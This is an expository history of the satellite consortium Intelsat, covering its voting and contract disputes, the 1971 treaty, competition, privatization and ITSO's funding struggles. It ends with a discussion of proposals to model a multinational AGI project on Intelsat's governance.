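Members complained more widely that Intelsat's money went to American companies. The State Department paper of 27 December 1968 gives the results as of 31 July that year.

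| Satellites | Contract total ($ million) | Work done outside the United States ($ million) | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat II | 32.7 | 0.3 | 0.9% |
| Intelsat III | 32.4 | 2.2 | 6.6% |
| Intelsat IV | 54.8 | 19.4 | 35% |

Excluding Intelsat IV, Intelsat's contracts totaled $97.8 million, of which foreign companies received 3.1%. British companies received just under 1%, although Britain's quota was more than 7%. West German companies received 0.6%, although West Germany's quota was more than 5%.

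The Intelsat IV contract was a large improvement for the Europeans, though the CIA later put its foreign share lower, at 28% or more. The contract did little to change where Intelsat spent its money overall. By 1972, the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of its spending. The 92% figure covers all of Intelsat's spending, so it is not directly comparable with the share of a single satellite contract.

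The State Department attributed the imbalance to the American lead in space technology and to the difficulty of dividing contracts among so many countries. It acknowledged that the European share of Intelsat IV had required "considerable bending" of the rule that Intelsat should buy the best equipment at the best price. It estimated that European participation raised the cost of the program by $4.4 million, or about 8% of the price Hughes charged.

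All the members shared this extra cost in proportion to their quotas. Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia and several Latin American countries were uneasy because they didn't plan to build satellites and didn't want to finance a satellite industry in Europe. Argentina proposed that Intelsat compensate countries without such industries by adding the cost of technical assistance to its contracts, but no other member had supported the idea by the end of 1968.

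France instead argued that the 1964 rule contradicted itself, because Intelsat could not both buy at the best price and distribute work by quota. The French wanted separate ownership of some satellites, so that each country could use its money to build up its own industry.

### What the United States offered in 1967

The Committee's report on permanent arrangements was due by January 1969, but the United States made its proposals in October 1967. *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* proposed recalculating each member's share every year from its actual use of the satellites. Comsat would have lost its guaranteed minimum vote and would have had to account for half the use to keep half the votes. The United States also proposed capping any member's vote at 50% and requiring a two-thirds majority for every substantive decision, so Comsat could no longer have passed even routine substantive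 measures alone.

The plan still protected Comsat well. With 50% of the votes, it could have blocked any substantive decision, and it would have needed only another 16.7% to pass one. Comsat would also have remained manager. The governing body could recommend a replacement, which an assembly of all the members would then have to approve. But the draft treaty of February 1969 required two-thirds of the governing body's votes for the recommendation, so Comsat could have blocked its dismissal as long as it held more than a third of the votes.

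American officials knew this part of the plan was unpopular. In the margins of the 1969 draft, they noted how much support the Committee's report recorded for various ideas, on a six-step scale from "unanimous" down to "proposal." For the clause naming Comsat as manager, they cited only passages with the two lowest grades.

### The conference of 1969 to 1971

The conference opened in February 1969. Leonard Marks, one of Comsat's original directors, led the American delegation, which held that Comsat should stay on as manager "for the foreseeable future," with staff from other member countries. The Office of Telecommunications Management had just described management leadership as the cornerstone of the American contribution to Intelsat. But the FCC had drafted a paper on a fallback position by 31 January, weeks before the talks began.

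Several partners wanted an international body to take over the management. They also wanted Intelsat to have legal personality, which would let it own property and sign contracts in its own name. Until then it had been a joint venture, and Comsat had signed most of its contracts. Comsat's lawyers replied that the joint venture worked well and that a change might cost the company several million dollars a year in American taxes. They doubted these arguments would persuade anyone, because they thought the partners' real purpose was political, to "reduce the dependence on and influence of Comsat."

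The Europeans also wanted the right to set up regional systems. The American draft would have barred members from using any satellites except Intelsat's for international public services, and a member that broke the rule could eventually have lost its membership. If the Europeans insisted, the American delegation was prepared to accept regional systems that covered a compact area, but only after Intelsat's governing body had found them technically and economically compatible with Intelsat's satellites.

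Television caused another disagreement. Belgium, France, West Germany and Switzerland were among the countries worried that satellites might one day broadcast unwanted foreign programs directly into people's homes. The Americans did not want to restrict what Intelsat's satellites could carry, and hoped to leave the subject to a United Nations committee.

Developing countries had reasons to support each side. They wanted cheap service, which favored the American position on contracts, but equal votes in an assembly would give them influence that their small quotas did not. The State Department expected countries outside Europe to resist European demands for contracts, though it was unsure whether the Latin Americans would keep resisting.

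Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that ended the deadlock. The United States had brought both countries into the 1964 talks as a counterweight to the Europeans, so it could not easily dismiss their plan as a European one. Their interests also lay between the two sides. Australia disliked paying more for European equipment. Japan had suggested that Intelsat buy by open tender, based on the best quality and lowest price, but also take steps to spread the work among more members.

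The table compares the American position from 1967 to 1969 with the final terms in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) and its companion agreement for operators.

| Subject | American position | Definitive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Members' shares | Based on use, recalculated yearly | Based on use, recalculated yearly |
| Limit on one member's vote | 50% | 40% |
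| Manager | Comsat, until the members agreed to replace it | Comsat as a contractor for six years, then an international staff |
| Assembly | One body, whose decisions needed the support of members with two-thirds of the shares | Two bodies, each with one vote per member |
| Legal status | Joint venture | Organization with legal personality, which owned the satellites |
| Separate international systems | Prohibited, with a possible exception for compact regions | Allowed after consultation |
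| Contracts | Best quality, price and delivery first, wide participation second | Best combination of quality, price and delivery; between equal bids, the choice that would stimulate worldwide competition |

The United States lost the arguments over the manager, legal status and separate systems, but largely won those over shares and contracts. The Europeans had fought for the 1964 instruction to distribute comparable contracts in proportion to quotas, and the new treaty dropped it.

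### Why did the United States give way?

The 1964 treaty obliged the United States to negotiate, but not to accept a particular result. The interim agreements stayed in force until new ones replaced them. The new ones needed the support of members with two-thirds of the quotas and could not take effect without the United States, which could have let the talks drag on while Comsat kept its majority.

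Doing so would have broken the bargain of 1964. Other governments had accepted Comsat's control because it was temporary, and by 1969 many more governments had joined. The United States could block a settlement it disliked, but it could not bring its own into force without the support of two-thirds of the governments. Few had an obvious reason to want Comsat as permanent manager.

Europe's growing capability also made delay less attractive. European companies had done less than 1% of the work on Intelsat II but did a large part of it on Intelsat IV, and France and West Germany were building the Symphonie satellite. Europe had no rocket that could launch a commercial system, but Europa II failed only in November 1971, six months after the talks ended. So during the talks, American negotiators had to allow for the possibility that Europe would soon launch its own satellites.

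American officials had worried about a breakaway since at least 1966. The State Department wrote in its 1968 paper that the United States would have to be generous about industrial cooperation if it wanted strict rules on contracts without more pressure for "undesirable separate systems." If the Europeans had left together, Comsat would have risked losing its partners at the other end of the Atlantic routes.

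Fear of a breakaway probably best explains why the United States gave way on separate systems. It is less convincing as the whole explanation, because the United States still controlled the launches that a rival would need in the near future. Comsat probably lost the management more because the other members outnumbered the United States and because of the promise made in 1964.

Giving up the majority was also a limited concession, because the United States had already proposed to base shares on use. Under that proposal, Comsat would have lost its majority anyway once other countries accounted for more than half of the traffic. The final agreements made this happen sooner and reduced Comsat's power to block decisions.

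The agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and had to come into force within 18 months. They did so eight days before the deadline.

### The four organs

The 1971 treaty divided Intelsat's work among four organs. The Assembly of Parties consisted of the member governments, normally met every two years and gave each country one vote. Substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those present and voting. The Assembly considered general policy, voted on amendments to the treaty and gave its findings on separate satellite systems. It also had to authorize specialized uses of Intelsat's satellites, including television broadcasts directly to the public. The countries that feared such broadcasts could therefore vote on them in a body where the United States had only one vote.

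The operators met every year in the Meeting of Signatories, where each also had one vote and a two-thirds rule applied. The Meeting set general rules for approving earth stations, allotting capacity and charging for it. It could also raise the limit on the members' net investment and outstanding contracts, which was initially $500 million. The Board of Governors could exceed the limit by up to 10% without the Meeting's approval.

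The Board of Governors replaced the Committee and made most of the important decisions. It chose the satellites, approved budgets and contracts, and set charges within the general rules. The fourth organ was the executive, the staff who would run Intelsat from day to day.

Equal voting in the Assembly gave small countries only limited power, because the treaty barred each organ from interfering in another's responsibilities. If the Assembly disliked a satellite that the Board had chosen, it could recommend a change. The Board had to consider the recommendation and explain its response, but did not have to follow it. The United States had wanted an assembly without general decision-making power, and largely got one.

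Small members gained better access to the Board. It was to have about 20 governors, each representing one large signatory or a group of smaller ones with a large enough combined share. Any five signatories from the same region could also apply for a seat regardless of their shares, up to two such seats per region and five in all. Five countries with the minimum share of 0.05% each could therefore have a governor with a combined share of only 0.25%, whereas the 1964 rules required 1.5%.

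### Shares and votes on the Board

Each signatory's investment share equaled its share of satellite use, which Intelsat measured by the charges the signatory owed over the previous six months. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March, and signatories whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen. If Intelsat's net assets were worth $200 million and a country's share of use rose from 2% to 3%, its operator would pay $2 million for the additional 1%. An operator could keep a smaller share only if it asked to and others were willing to take on the difference.

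Each signatory's votes followed its investment share, except that most domestic use counted toward the share but not the votes. Domestic traffic that crossed the high seas or foreign territory did count toward votes, so Comsat still got votes for calls between the mainland and Hawaii.

The other adjustment was the 40% cap on any governor's share of the total vote. The Board divided any excess equally among the other governors. With 20 governors and Comsat at 52%, for example, each of the other 19 would receive about 0.63 percentage points. A governor with 8% would rise to 8.63%, while a regional group with 0.25% would rise to 0.88%, more than three times its original vote. The cap did not apply to ownership or costs, so Comsat would still have to provide 52% of the capital.

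The Board had to try to reach unanimous decisions. If it failed, a substantive proposal could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it
- all the governors except three supported it, whatever their votes

Suppose again that the Board had 20 governors and Comsat had 40% of the votes. Comsat and four other governors with a combined 27% could pass a proposal against the wishes of the remaining 15. If Comsat opposed a proposal, its supporters would have at most 60% of the votes, too few for a two-thirds majority, but they could still pass it if 17 governors agreed. Comsat would therefore need at least three allies to block a proposal, so that no more than 16 governors could support it.

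This was a large change from 1964, when the other members could not pass anything that Comsat opposed. It also differed from the American proposal, which would have let Comsat block decisions alone. Comsat could no longer prevent a meeting by staying away, either, because there was a quorum as long as no more than three governors were absent.

### Separate systems under Article XIV(d)

The preamble kept the aim of a single global system, but Article XIV allowed members to set up their own satellites after consulting Intelsat, under procedures that depended on the satellites' purpose. For domestic public services, a member consulted the Board, which considered only whether the satellites were technically compatible with Intelsat's. The treaty did not apply to satellites used solely for national security.

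Article XIV(d) set a stricter procedure for international public services, which were Intelsat's main business. The member had to give the Assembly all relevant information, through the Board, before it acquired or used the satellites. The Assembly then considered whether the system:

- was technically compatible with Intelsat's use of radio frequencies and orbital positions
- would avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat
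- would leave members free to establish direct links with one another through Intelsat

The Assembly had six months to give its findings as recommendations. The article required a member to consult the Assembly, but did not expressly require it to follow the recommendations. A negative finding could still hinder a member in the 1970s, when it would probably need an American rocket and the United States took Intelsat's recommendation into account. The treaty also did not define "significant economic harm", so governments could argue over its meaning when the United States authorized competitors to Intelsat in 1984.

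### The handover to an international staff

Comsat lost the management gradually, though Shifflet dates its removal to 1973. The treaty first kept Comsat in its old role on its old terms. Intelsat then had to hire Comsat under a management contract that would end in February 1979, six years after the treaty came into force. Comsat would recover its costs and receive a fixed yearly fee.

During this period the treaty split the work between a new secretary general and Comsat. The secretary general kept the accounts, prepared budgets, recommended charges and approved standard earth stations. Comsat continued to do most of the technical work. It recommended research, evaluated bids, negotiated and signed the satellite contracts, and ran the control centers. The secretary general could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part, and had no authority to supervise Comsat, which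 answered directly to the Board.

The members had not agreed in detail on what would replace Comsat, so the treaty set deadlines for deciding. The Board had to begin a study within a year, using reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. It had to send its recommendations to the Assembly by February 1977, and the Assembly had to settle the structure of the new staff by February 1978.

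A director general, appointed by the Board and confirmed by the Assembly, was to take office by the end of 1976. The director general would take over the secretary general's duties and supervise Comsat. This gave the new management about two years to learn the work before Comsat's contract ended. The transition finished in 1979, on the treaty's schedule.

### The influence that remained

Comsat could still do business with Intelsat after 1979. Under the treaty, the director general had to contract out technical and operational work as far as practicable, and Comsat had more experience with it than any other company. Comsat also remained the American signatory. Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington, and the requirement to choose the best bids continued to favor American satellite manufacturers while they kept their lead.

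Comsat also looked for income in other parts of the satellite industry. Shifflet suggests that losing its majority and the manager's role pushed it to do so. By 1979 the FCC was concerned that these activities might interfere with Comsat's duties to Intelsat, and in 1980 it proposed splitting Comsat into two companies.

The American government kept some power over changes to the treaty. An amendment normally needed ratification by two-thirds of the governments, and their operators had to hold two-thirds of the investment shares. The United States could block such an amendment on its own if Comsat's share was more than a third. But an amendment could also take effect if 85% of the governments ratified it, regardless of their shares.

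Comsat's remaining power on the Board depended on the American share of traffic. If other countries' use grew faster than American use, Comsat's vote would fall below 40%. Once it fell below a third, the other governors could reach a two-thirds majority without Comsat.

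## What did Intelsat deliver, and why was it privatized?

Within twenty years Intelsat brought satellite service to about 170 countries and territories, and its charges kept falling. But it charged the same price on every route, which made the busy Atlantic routes attractive to competitors. From 1984 the United States, which had promoted a single system, let competitors in. In 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company. They left a small treaty body to protect universal service, but it had little money and few means of enforcement.

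### Capacity, coverage and charges

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, started service in 1965 with 240 circuits over the Atlantic, and by July 1969 Intelsat covered the world. By the mid-1980s it had 16 satellites, and each fifth-generation satellite could carry 12,000 circuits and two television channels. *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985) compares Intelsat's growth in the Atlantic region with that of undersea cables at least 500 miles long. The last column gives Intelsat's share of the two combined.

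| Year | Cable circuits | Intelsat circuits | Intelsat's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2,006 | 240 | 11 |
| 1968 | 3,454 | 1,513 | 30 |
| 1972 | 10,579 | 10,133 | 49 |
| 1976 | 24,389 | 13,054 | 35 |
| 1979 | 38,089 | 16,442 | 30 |
| 1982 | 44,509 | 42,253 | 49 |

Intelsat's capacity there grew by about 35% a year. Worldwide, it carried roughly two-thirds of all telecommunications traffic across the oceans.

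Prices fell too. In *INTELSAT*, a mid-1980s defense of the organization, Pelton calculated that a unit of capacity in orbit cost almost 100 times less than in 1965. Intelsat had cut its charges twelve times, and after inflation they were about one-twentieth of their 1965 level.

Intelsat was also cheap to run, with fewer than 600 staff and operating costs of only 30% of revenue. The rest of the revenue went toward recovering the members' investment and paying them a return. After 1973 the members invested in proportion to their use, so they paid most of this return to themselves. The return is therefore a poor measure of Intelsat's success, and most members gained mainly from cheap capacity.

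Callers saw much less of this gain because Intelsat's charge, according to Pelton, was typically 8% or less of what a customer paid for a complete international circuit. The rest went to earth stations, local networks and the national telephone operators, whose markups Cowhey and Aronson describe as enormous.

### Better satellites or a better organization?

Most of the fall in cost came from better satellites. One fifth-generation satellite had 50 times as many circuits as Early Bird, and the manufacturers who made this possible also worked for other customers. Cable capacity also grew quickly, increasing 22-fold in the Atlantic region between 1965 and 1982 under the older arrangement in which operators shared ownership of each cable.

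Intelsat made it easier to use very large satellites. A satellite with twice the capacity usually costs less than twice as much, so it was cheaper to pool the traffic of 100 countries than to divide it among several systems. But Cowhey and Aronson report that Intelsat used only 49.7% of its circuits on average from 1981 to 1983. A new transatlantic cable had opened and a recession had slowed demand, but critics also blamed Intelsat for buying bigger satellites than it needed. If half the circuits are idle, each circuit in use costs twice as much as it would if all were in use, which cancels part of the saving.

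Intelsat's share of traffic depended partly on regulation. An FCC rule required American carriers to balance their use of satellites and cables. AT&T, which owned part of the cables, might otherwise have sent more of its calls through them.

Wide coverage is easier to credit to Intelsat. It served about 60 non-member countries and territories on the same terms as its owners. In Tonga, according to Pelton, exporters who negotiated by satellite received up to 30% more for their goods, and importers saved a similar proportion. A private company might eventually have served Tonga too, but it would have had little reason to do so quickly.

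Intelsat was slower to offer new services. Its satellites transmitted at low power and needed large, expensive earth stations. Many domestic systems already used satellites powerful enough to reach a small dish on a customer's roof, bypassing the large stations and local telephone lines. Intelsat and its challengers agreed that these ground facilities accounted for about 90% of the cost of a transatlantic call, so Intelsat had achieved its great savings in the other 10%. Its owners had little reason to change this, because most of them ran the telephone networks that customers with small dishes would no longer need.

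### One price for every route

Intelsat charged the same price for a given service on busy and nearly empty routes. Its cost per circuit varied widely, because a satellite costs about the same whether it is full or not.

Suppose two satellites each cost $20 million a year. One carries 8,000 circuits over the Atlantic and the other carries 2,000 over the Indian Ocean. If each region paid its own costs, an Atlantic circuit would cost $2,500 a year and an Indian Ocean circuit $10,000. At a uniform price, every circuit would cost $4,000. Atlantic users would then pay $12 million a year more than their satellite costs, which would cover the shortfall on the Indian Ocean satellite.

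A competitor that served only the Atlantic could charge $3,000 and still make a profit. If it took half of the Atlantic circuits, Intelsat would have to spread its $40 million in costs over the remaining 6,000 circuits, and the uniform price would rise to about $6,700. More Atlantic customers would then have a reason to leave.

Intelsat calculated that about 60 countries benefited from averaging. Critics replied that the subsidy was poorly targeted, because many countries with little traffic were not poor. They added that a poor country's main expense was often the earth station, which averaging did not reduce. Intelsat's design required large stations, which made it uneconomic to serve many small users in developing countries, though the system was originally meant partly for them.

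Averaging prices made a circuit cheaper for a country that already had a station, but a different satellite might have helped more people in poor countries. Intelsat could keep a uniform price only as long as its best customers had no other supplier.

### Domestic and regional systems

The first separate systems did not threaten the price structure much. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and the FCC had opened the American domestic market to competition. Intelsat also leased capacity to individual countries for domestic use, which made up about 20% of its traffic by the mid-1980s.

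Regional systems came next, and under Article XIV(d) of the 1971 treaty Intelsat had to consider whether they would cause it "significant economic harm." By 1985 it had approved five arrangements:

- Arabsat, for the Arab countries
- the European system run by Eutelsat
- Indonesia's Palapa-B satellites, which also served some neighboring countries
- a link between Algeria and the Soviet-led Intersputnik
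- American domestic satellites that also reached Canada and Bermuda

Even Intelsat's own consultants conceded that the test was vague. Intelsat apparently accepted that the European system would do no harm because the European telephone administrations said they would not use satellites at all if they could not have their own. Intelsat's officials defended the decision by saying that the traffic involved was small. They wanted to be stricter in future by adding up the effects of all the separate systems, and they persuaded Indonesia to drop a plan for a regional news service.

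### Orion's application and Reagan's decision

On 11 March 1983 a new American company, Orion Satellite Corporation, asked the FCC for permission to launch a satellite over the Atlantic. It planned to sell or lease capacity to large organizations for their internal communications, such as data links between a bank's offices. Four other companies soon applied. Orion had no satellites and no known customers, but it proposed to enter the region that held about two-thirds of Intelsat's circuits.

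The application came at a good time. The United States was breaking up AT&T's domestic monopoly, and many in Washington saw no reason to protect a monopoly abroad. The American stake in Intelsat, held by Comsat, had also shrunk from 61% in 1964 to 23% by 1985. Other countries would therefore bear most of any loss to Intelsat, while American companies and customers stood to gain from competition. Intelsat still depended heavily on the United States, because about half its traffic began or ended there.

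Intelsat's members voted unanimously against Orion's plan at an Assembly in October 1983. Intelsat spent $2 million on lobbying in 1984, and Pelton counted more than 70 countries that sent letters or diplomatic notes to American agencies.

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 allowed additional satellite systems if the national interest required them, and on 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest did require them. His administration barred the new systems from connecting to the public telephone network. It also required at least one foreign government to authorize each system and join the United States in consulting Intelsat about it. The United States therefore kept to the treaty's consultation procedure but abandoned the policy of a single system.

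### The case for and against competition

Intelsat's defenders argued that competitors would take its most profitable traffic and raise charges for everyone else. Consultants working for Intelsat estimated that losing its monopoly would raise the cost of using its satellites by 15 to 36%. Orion answered that it would create a market for services Intelsat did not offer. Intelsat said its idle circuits showed that it could not afford to lose customers, while critics saw them as a sign of poor planning.

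The two sides also disagreed about whether private traffic could be kept separate. Cowhey and Aronson describe how a bank could receive a call from its European branch over an Orion circuit and route the call through its own switchboard to a customer on the local telephone network. Regulators could forbid this but would have trouble detecting it, so the ban on connecting to the public network protected Intelsat less than it appeared to.

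Pelton compared satellites and cables to railways and asked how many lines investors should build over the same route. He worried that the United States would attract too much capital into duplicate systems, leaving less for developing countries that had few telephones. He also objected to how the United States was acting. He thought that if it wanted different rules, it should renegotiate the treaty, as the members had done from 1969 to 1971.

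Advocates of competition had a good argument that it encouraged innovation. Intelsat was starting to market a business service to the same customers that Orion wanted, and by early 1985 it was asking for a treaty amendment that would let it charge different prices on different routes. Intelsat may have been developing the new services before Orion applied, but it asked for flexible prices in direct response to the threat of competition.

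Competition arrived more slowly than either side expected. Foreign telephone administrations controlled the other end of every link and had little reason to help a rival to Intelsat, which they owned. The first company to succeed, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in June 1988, on a European Ariane rocket. Orion did not launch one until 1994. As a result, for several years competition did much less damage to Intelsat than its defenders had feared.

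### Fiber-optic cables

Undersea fiber-optic cables were more serious competition. TAT-8, the first to cross the Atlantic, opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once, almost as many as all of Intelsat's Atlantic circuits in 1982. Later cables carried far more. Cables also avoided the quarter-second delay of a geostationary satellite.

Fiber was best suited to the busy routes between rich countries, whose revenue had subsidized everyone else. Satellites kept their advantage in places without cables and in television, because one satellite can send the same program to a whole continent. Intelsat's members had promised not to set up competing satellites without consultation, but the treaty placed no such limit on cables. Many of the operators that owned Intelsat also owned cables.

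Even if Reagan had rejected every application, Intelsat would still have lost much of its Atlantic telephone traffic. His decision mattered more for television and private business networks, where PanAmSat competed directly. It also showed the other members that the United States, which had founded the single system, no longer supported it.

### From treaty organization to company

By the 1990s Intelsat was competing with private companies under rules written for a monopoly. Its governing bodies had to reconcile the interests of more than 100 governments and operators, many of which had investments in rival systems, and it could not sell shares to the public to raise money. As a treaty organization, Intelsat was also immune from lawsuits and paid no tax on its income. Its competitors argued that it should either give up these privileges or stay out of their markets.

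Intelsat's members decided in 1999 to turn its business into a company. In March 2000 the United States added pressure with the ORBIT Act, which required Intelsat to privatize in a way that would not harm competition in the American market. If Intelsat did not comply, the FCC could restrict the services it sold in the United States. The members had already chosen privatization, so the Act probably affected the terms and timing more than the decision itself.

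The Assembly adopted the necessary treaty amendments in Washington on 17 November 2000, according to the Luxembourg parliament's file on them, *Projet de loi 4912* (2023). In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and other commercial assets to a new company, Intelsat, Ltd., and the former signatories became its shareholders. In 2006 the company bought PanAmSat, its first private competitor.

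### The public duties after 2001

The governments did not want to leave poorer countries dependent on the company's goodwill, so they kept the treaty in force and renamed the remaining organization the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO). It now has 149 member states. Its job is to make sure the company follows three "core principles": global coverage, connections between all regions, and access for every country without discrimination.

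The treaty does this through a contract, the Public Services Agreement, in which the company accepted these duties in return for Intelsat's assets. Conny Kullman, who still headed the treaty organization and would soon be only the company's chief executive, signed it for both sides. The company also agreed to pay ITSO's costs, so ITSO depends on the company it supervises for its budget.

This worked for the first 18 years. A fund set up at privatization paid for ITSO until 2012, and the company then paid under three-year agreements. ITSO's yearly funding rose from $1.3 million in 2001 to about $1.8 million in 2019. In July 2019 the company cut the funding sharply without ITSO's consent, according to the ITSO director general's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026). The contract required the two sides only to negotiate the amount "in good faith," based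 on earlier spending.

ITSO took the company to arbitration late that year. According to Pelton, no member had used the treaty's arbitration procedure in Intelsat's first two decades. This case used up the fund of about $620,000 that ITSO kept for disputes. In May 2020, the company filed for bankruptcy in the United States, which stopped the arbitration before a final ruling. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025) presents this as the loss of a judgment in ITSO's favor, although nobody can know how the arbitrators would have decided.

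The bankruptcy put the Public Services Agreement at risk, because American law usually lets a bankrupt company reject a contract under which both sides still have duties to perform. Intelsat argued that the agreement was such a contract. Rejecting it would have freed the company from funding ITSO and from the core principles. ITSO replied that it owed the company nothing under the agreement, and that only the member governments could end the agreement, by ending the treaty. Intelsat came out of bankruptcy with the agreement still in force, but no court had decided whether the company could reject it. The question was still on the agenda for ITSO's 2026 Assembly, according to ITSO's *Convening letter AP 42* (2025).

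Meanwhile ITSO was short of money. Some member governments gave about $111,000 in 2021 and 2022 to keep it running and had not been repaid by early 2026. For the 2026 financial year, the company made what ITSO called a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $850,000, plus $149,000 for the Assembly. This was $356,000 less than the budget the members had approved, and the company then missed the first payment. ITSO's *External Auditors Report FY 2025* (2026) lists the note on whether the organization could continue operating among the most sensitive parts of the accounts.

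ITSO had limited powers and a limited budget. The company had stopped honoring an earlier agreement about what information it would supply. The contract set no penalties for neglecting the core principles, and ITSO could not start another arbitration without money. Special contracts that had protected the customers most dependent on Intelsat had also expired.

The better protection comes from national regulators. Intelsat's original orbital positions and radio frequencies, which ITSO calls the "common heritage" of its members, are registered through the United States and Britain. In 2008 the FCC tied Intelsat's licenses to the Public Services Agreement. Under a treaty amendment, if the company gives up these frequencies, misuses them or goes bankrupt, the two governments may let a company use them only if it has signed such an agreement. The members approved the amendment in 2007, but it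 took effect only in January 2017. It gives the two governments strong leverage over any operator, since a satellite is useless without frequencies, but ITSO has to persuade the governments to use that leverage.

### The purchase by SES

SES, based in Luxembourg, bought Intelsat for $3.1 billion in July 2025. When the FCC approved the purchase, it confirmed that SES would be subject to the public duties. Britain had not similarly confirmed this by October 2025.

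Relations improved quickly. On 8 December 2025 SES agreed to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year for three years, replacing the smaller offer for 2026. ITSO welcomed the stability, but the amount was still below the approved budget, was not adjusted for inflation, and did not refill the fund for disputes. ITSO (2026) then proposed budgets for the next two years that exactly matched SES's payments. The yearly payment is about 0.04% of the price SES paid for Intelsat, so affordability was never the main obstacle.

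ITSO's director general decided not to seek a stronger contract for now. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026) explains that SES took over the existing contract automatically when it bought Intelsat, that any amendment needs SES's consent, and that SES has no compelling reason to give it.

That position looked less secure by the autumn. Representatives of 85 members met in Washington from 30 September to 2 October 2026, and the Assembly confirmed SES's commitment to support ITSO through 2028. But according to Télé Satellite et Numérique's *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer*, the public duties now rest, under American law, on the Intelsat subsidiary alone. The members therefore looked closely at the subsidiary's statements of intent, which the United States supported. If the duties do not bind the parent company,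 SES could in principle move satellites or customers to other parts of the group, leaving the subsidiary less able to fulfill its duties.

Most countries now have cables or other satellite companies to choose from, so weak guarantees matter less than they would have in 1985. Remote places still have fewer alternatives. In October, France warned about the future after December 2026 of Intelsat 18, a satellite that serves its overseas territories (Belzamine, *Télécommunications : la France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale*).

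### Inmarsat and Eutelsat

Governments used Intelsat's design for two more organizations in the 1970s, Inmarsat, which served ships, and Eutelsat, which served Europe. Both began as treaty organizations in which national operators invested and voted in proportion to their shares. Inmarsat became a private company in 1999 and Eutelsat in 2001, and in each case a treaty body remained to oversee the company's public duties.

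The bodies that supervise Eutelsat and Inmarsat have had an easier time than ITSO. Eutelsat and its supervisor have amended their agreement seven times since 2001. Inmarsat's supervisor, IMSO, receives its full funding at the start of each year. IMSO oversees the satellite service that ships use for distress calls, and it now supervises Iridium and China's BeiDou as well as Inmarsat. A company needs international recognition to offer that service, so it probably has a stronger reason to cooperate with its supervisor than Intelsat had.

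## What would an Intelsat for AI look like?

In the most detailed proposal, nine countries would found a joint AGI project, the United States would hold 52% of it, and the most important decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The weighted voting and interim terms come from the 1964 agreements, while the limits on competing projects and the safeguards against an American takeover are new. The allies would have less power than the two-thirds rule suggests, because the United States might reach two-thirds alone if private companies bought the shares on offer.

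### The argument of 2025

In their 2025 report for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat showed several governments can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology and achieve what they intended. They also argue that both the United States and its allies did better than if the United States had acted alone.

Intelsat's record supports the first claim well, since it quickly covered the globe and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite service for more than a decade. The second claim is harder to test, because the realistic alternative was probably AT&T's planned partnership with foreign operators, which might have given the allies some of the same benefits. MacAskill and Hadshar concentrate on Intelsat's early years, so their argument gives little attention to competition and privatization.

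They draw several practical lessons from Intelsat. Weighted voting, with a higher threshold for important decisions, can let the leading country control most matters while giving its allies some influence. A small group of founders can agree faster than a large one, and interim terms let them start work before they have settled the hardest questions. A new project could also steer the technology by paying for useful applications and prohibiting dangerous ones. They cite the choice of the geostationary orbit as a historical example of steering, but the evidence for this is weak.

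AGI would be more valuable than satellite communications, which might make agreement easier. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion. If AGI could do every kind of work, even a small share of the profits would be worth a great deal, so allies might accept terms that favored the United States. But countries outside the project could then fall far behind, so sharing the gains with them would also matter more.

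MacAskill and Hadshar wrote that the Intelsat model is moot if centralizing AGI development is both undesirable and avoidable. They left open who should join, how to weight the votes and how to enforce the terms. In an online discussion of the report, one reader objected that a project with many members could not stop the technology from spreading. Forethought replied that membership could be small, and that each founder could hold only an encrypted piece of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. This idea reappeared in the design MacAskill published in January 2026.

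### Nine founders and a draft treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the design and a plain-English draft treaty. MacAskill posted the same text on a forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He describes it as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and does not currently plan to continue this line of research. He published it so that a concrete plan would exist if some event suddenly made governments much more interested in a joint project.

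MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from two features. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, so it could slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race. It would also limit the leading country's power, to reduce the risk that its government used AI to become a dictatorship. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries need influence over only a few decisions to secure most of these benefits, and the United States would make the rest.

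The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the other four supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. Taiwan, home of the leading chip manufacturer TSMC, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. China, Taiwan and the European Union could all buy shares later. MacAskill would like some of the other democracies to form a coalition before approaching the United States, much as the Europeans did in 1963.

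The design divides the ownership as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for countries in good standing, half of it in equal amounts and half by population
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. In a project of that size, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion, or about $19 billion each if they split it evenly. The members would also have to cover the 10% that countries in good standing receive without investing.

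The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for much larger training runs than the companies would otherwise attempt, perhaps three or ten times larger, and it would own the resulting models.

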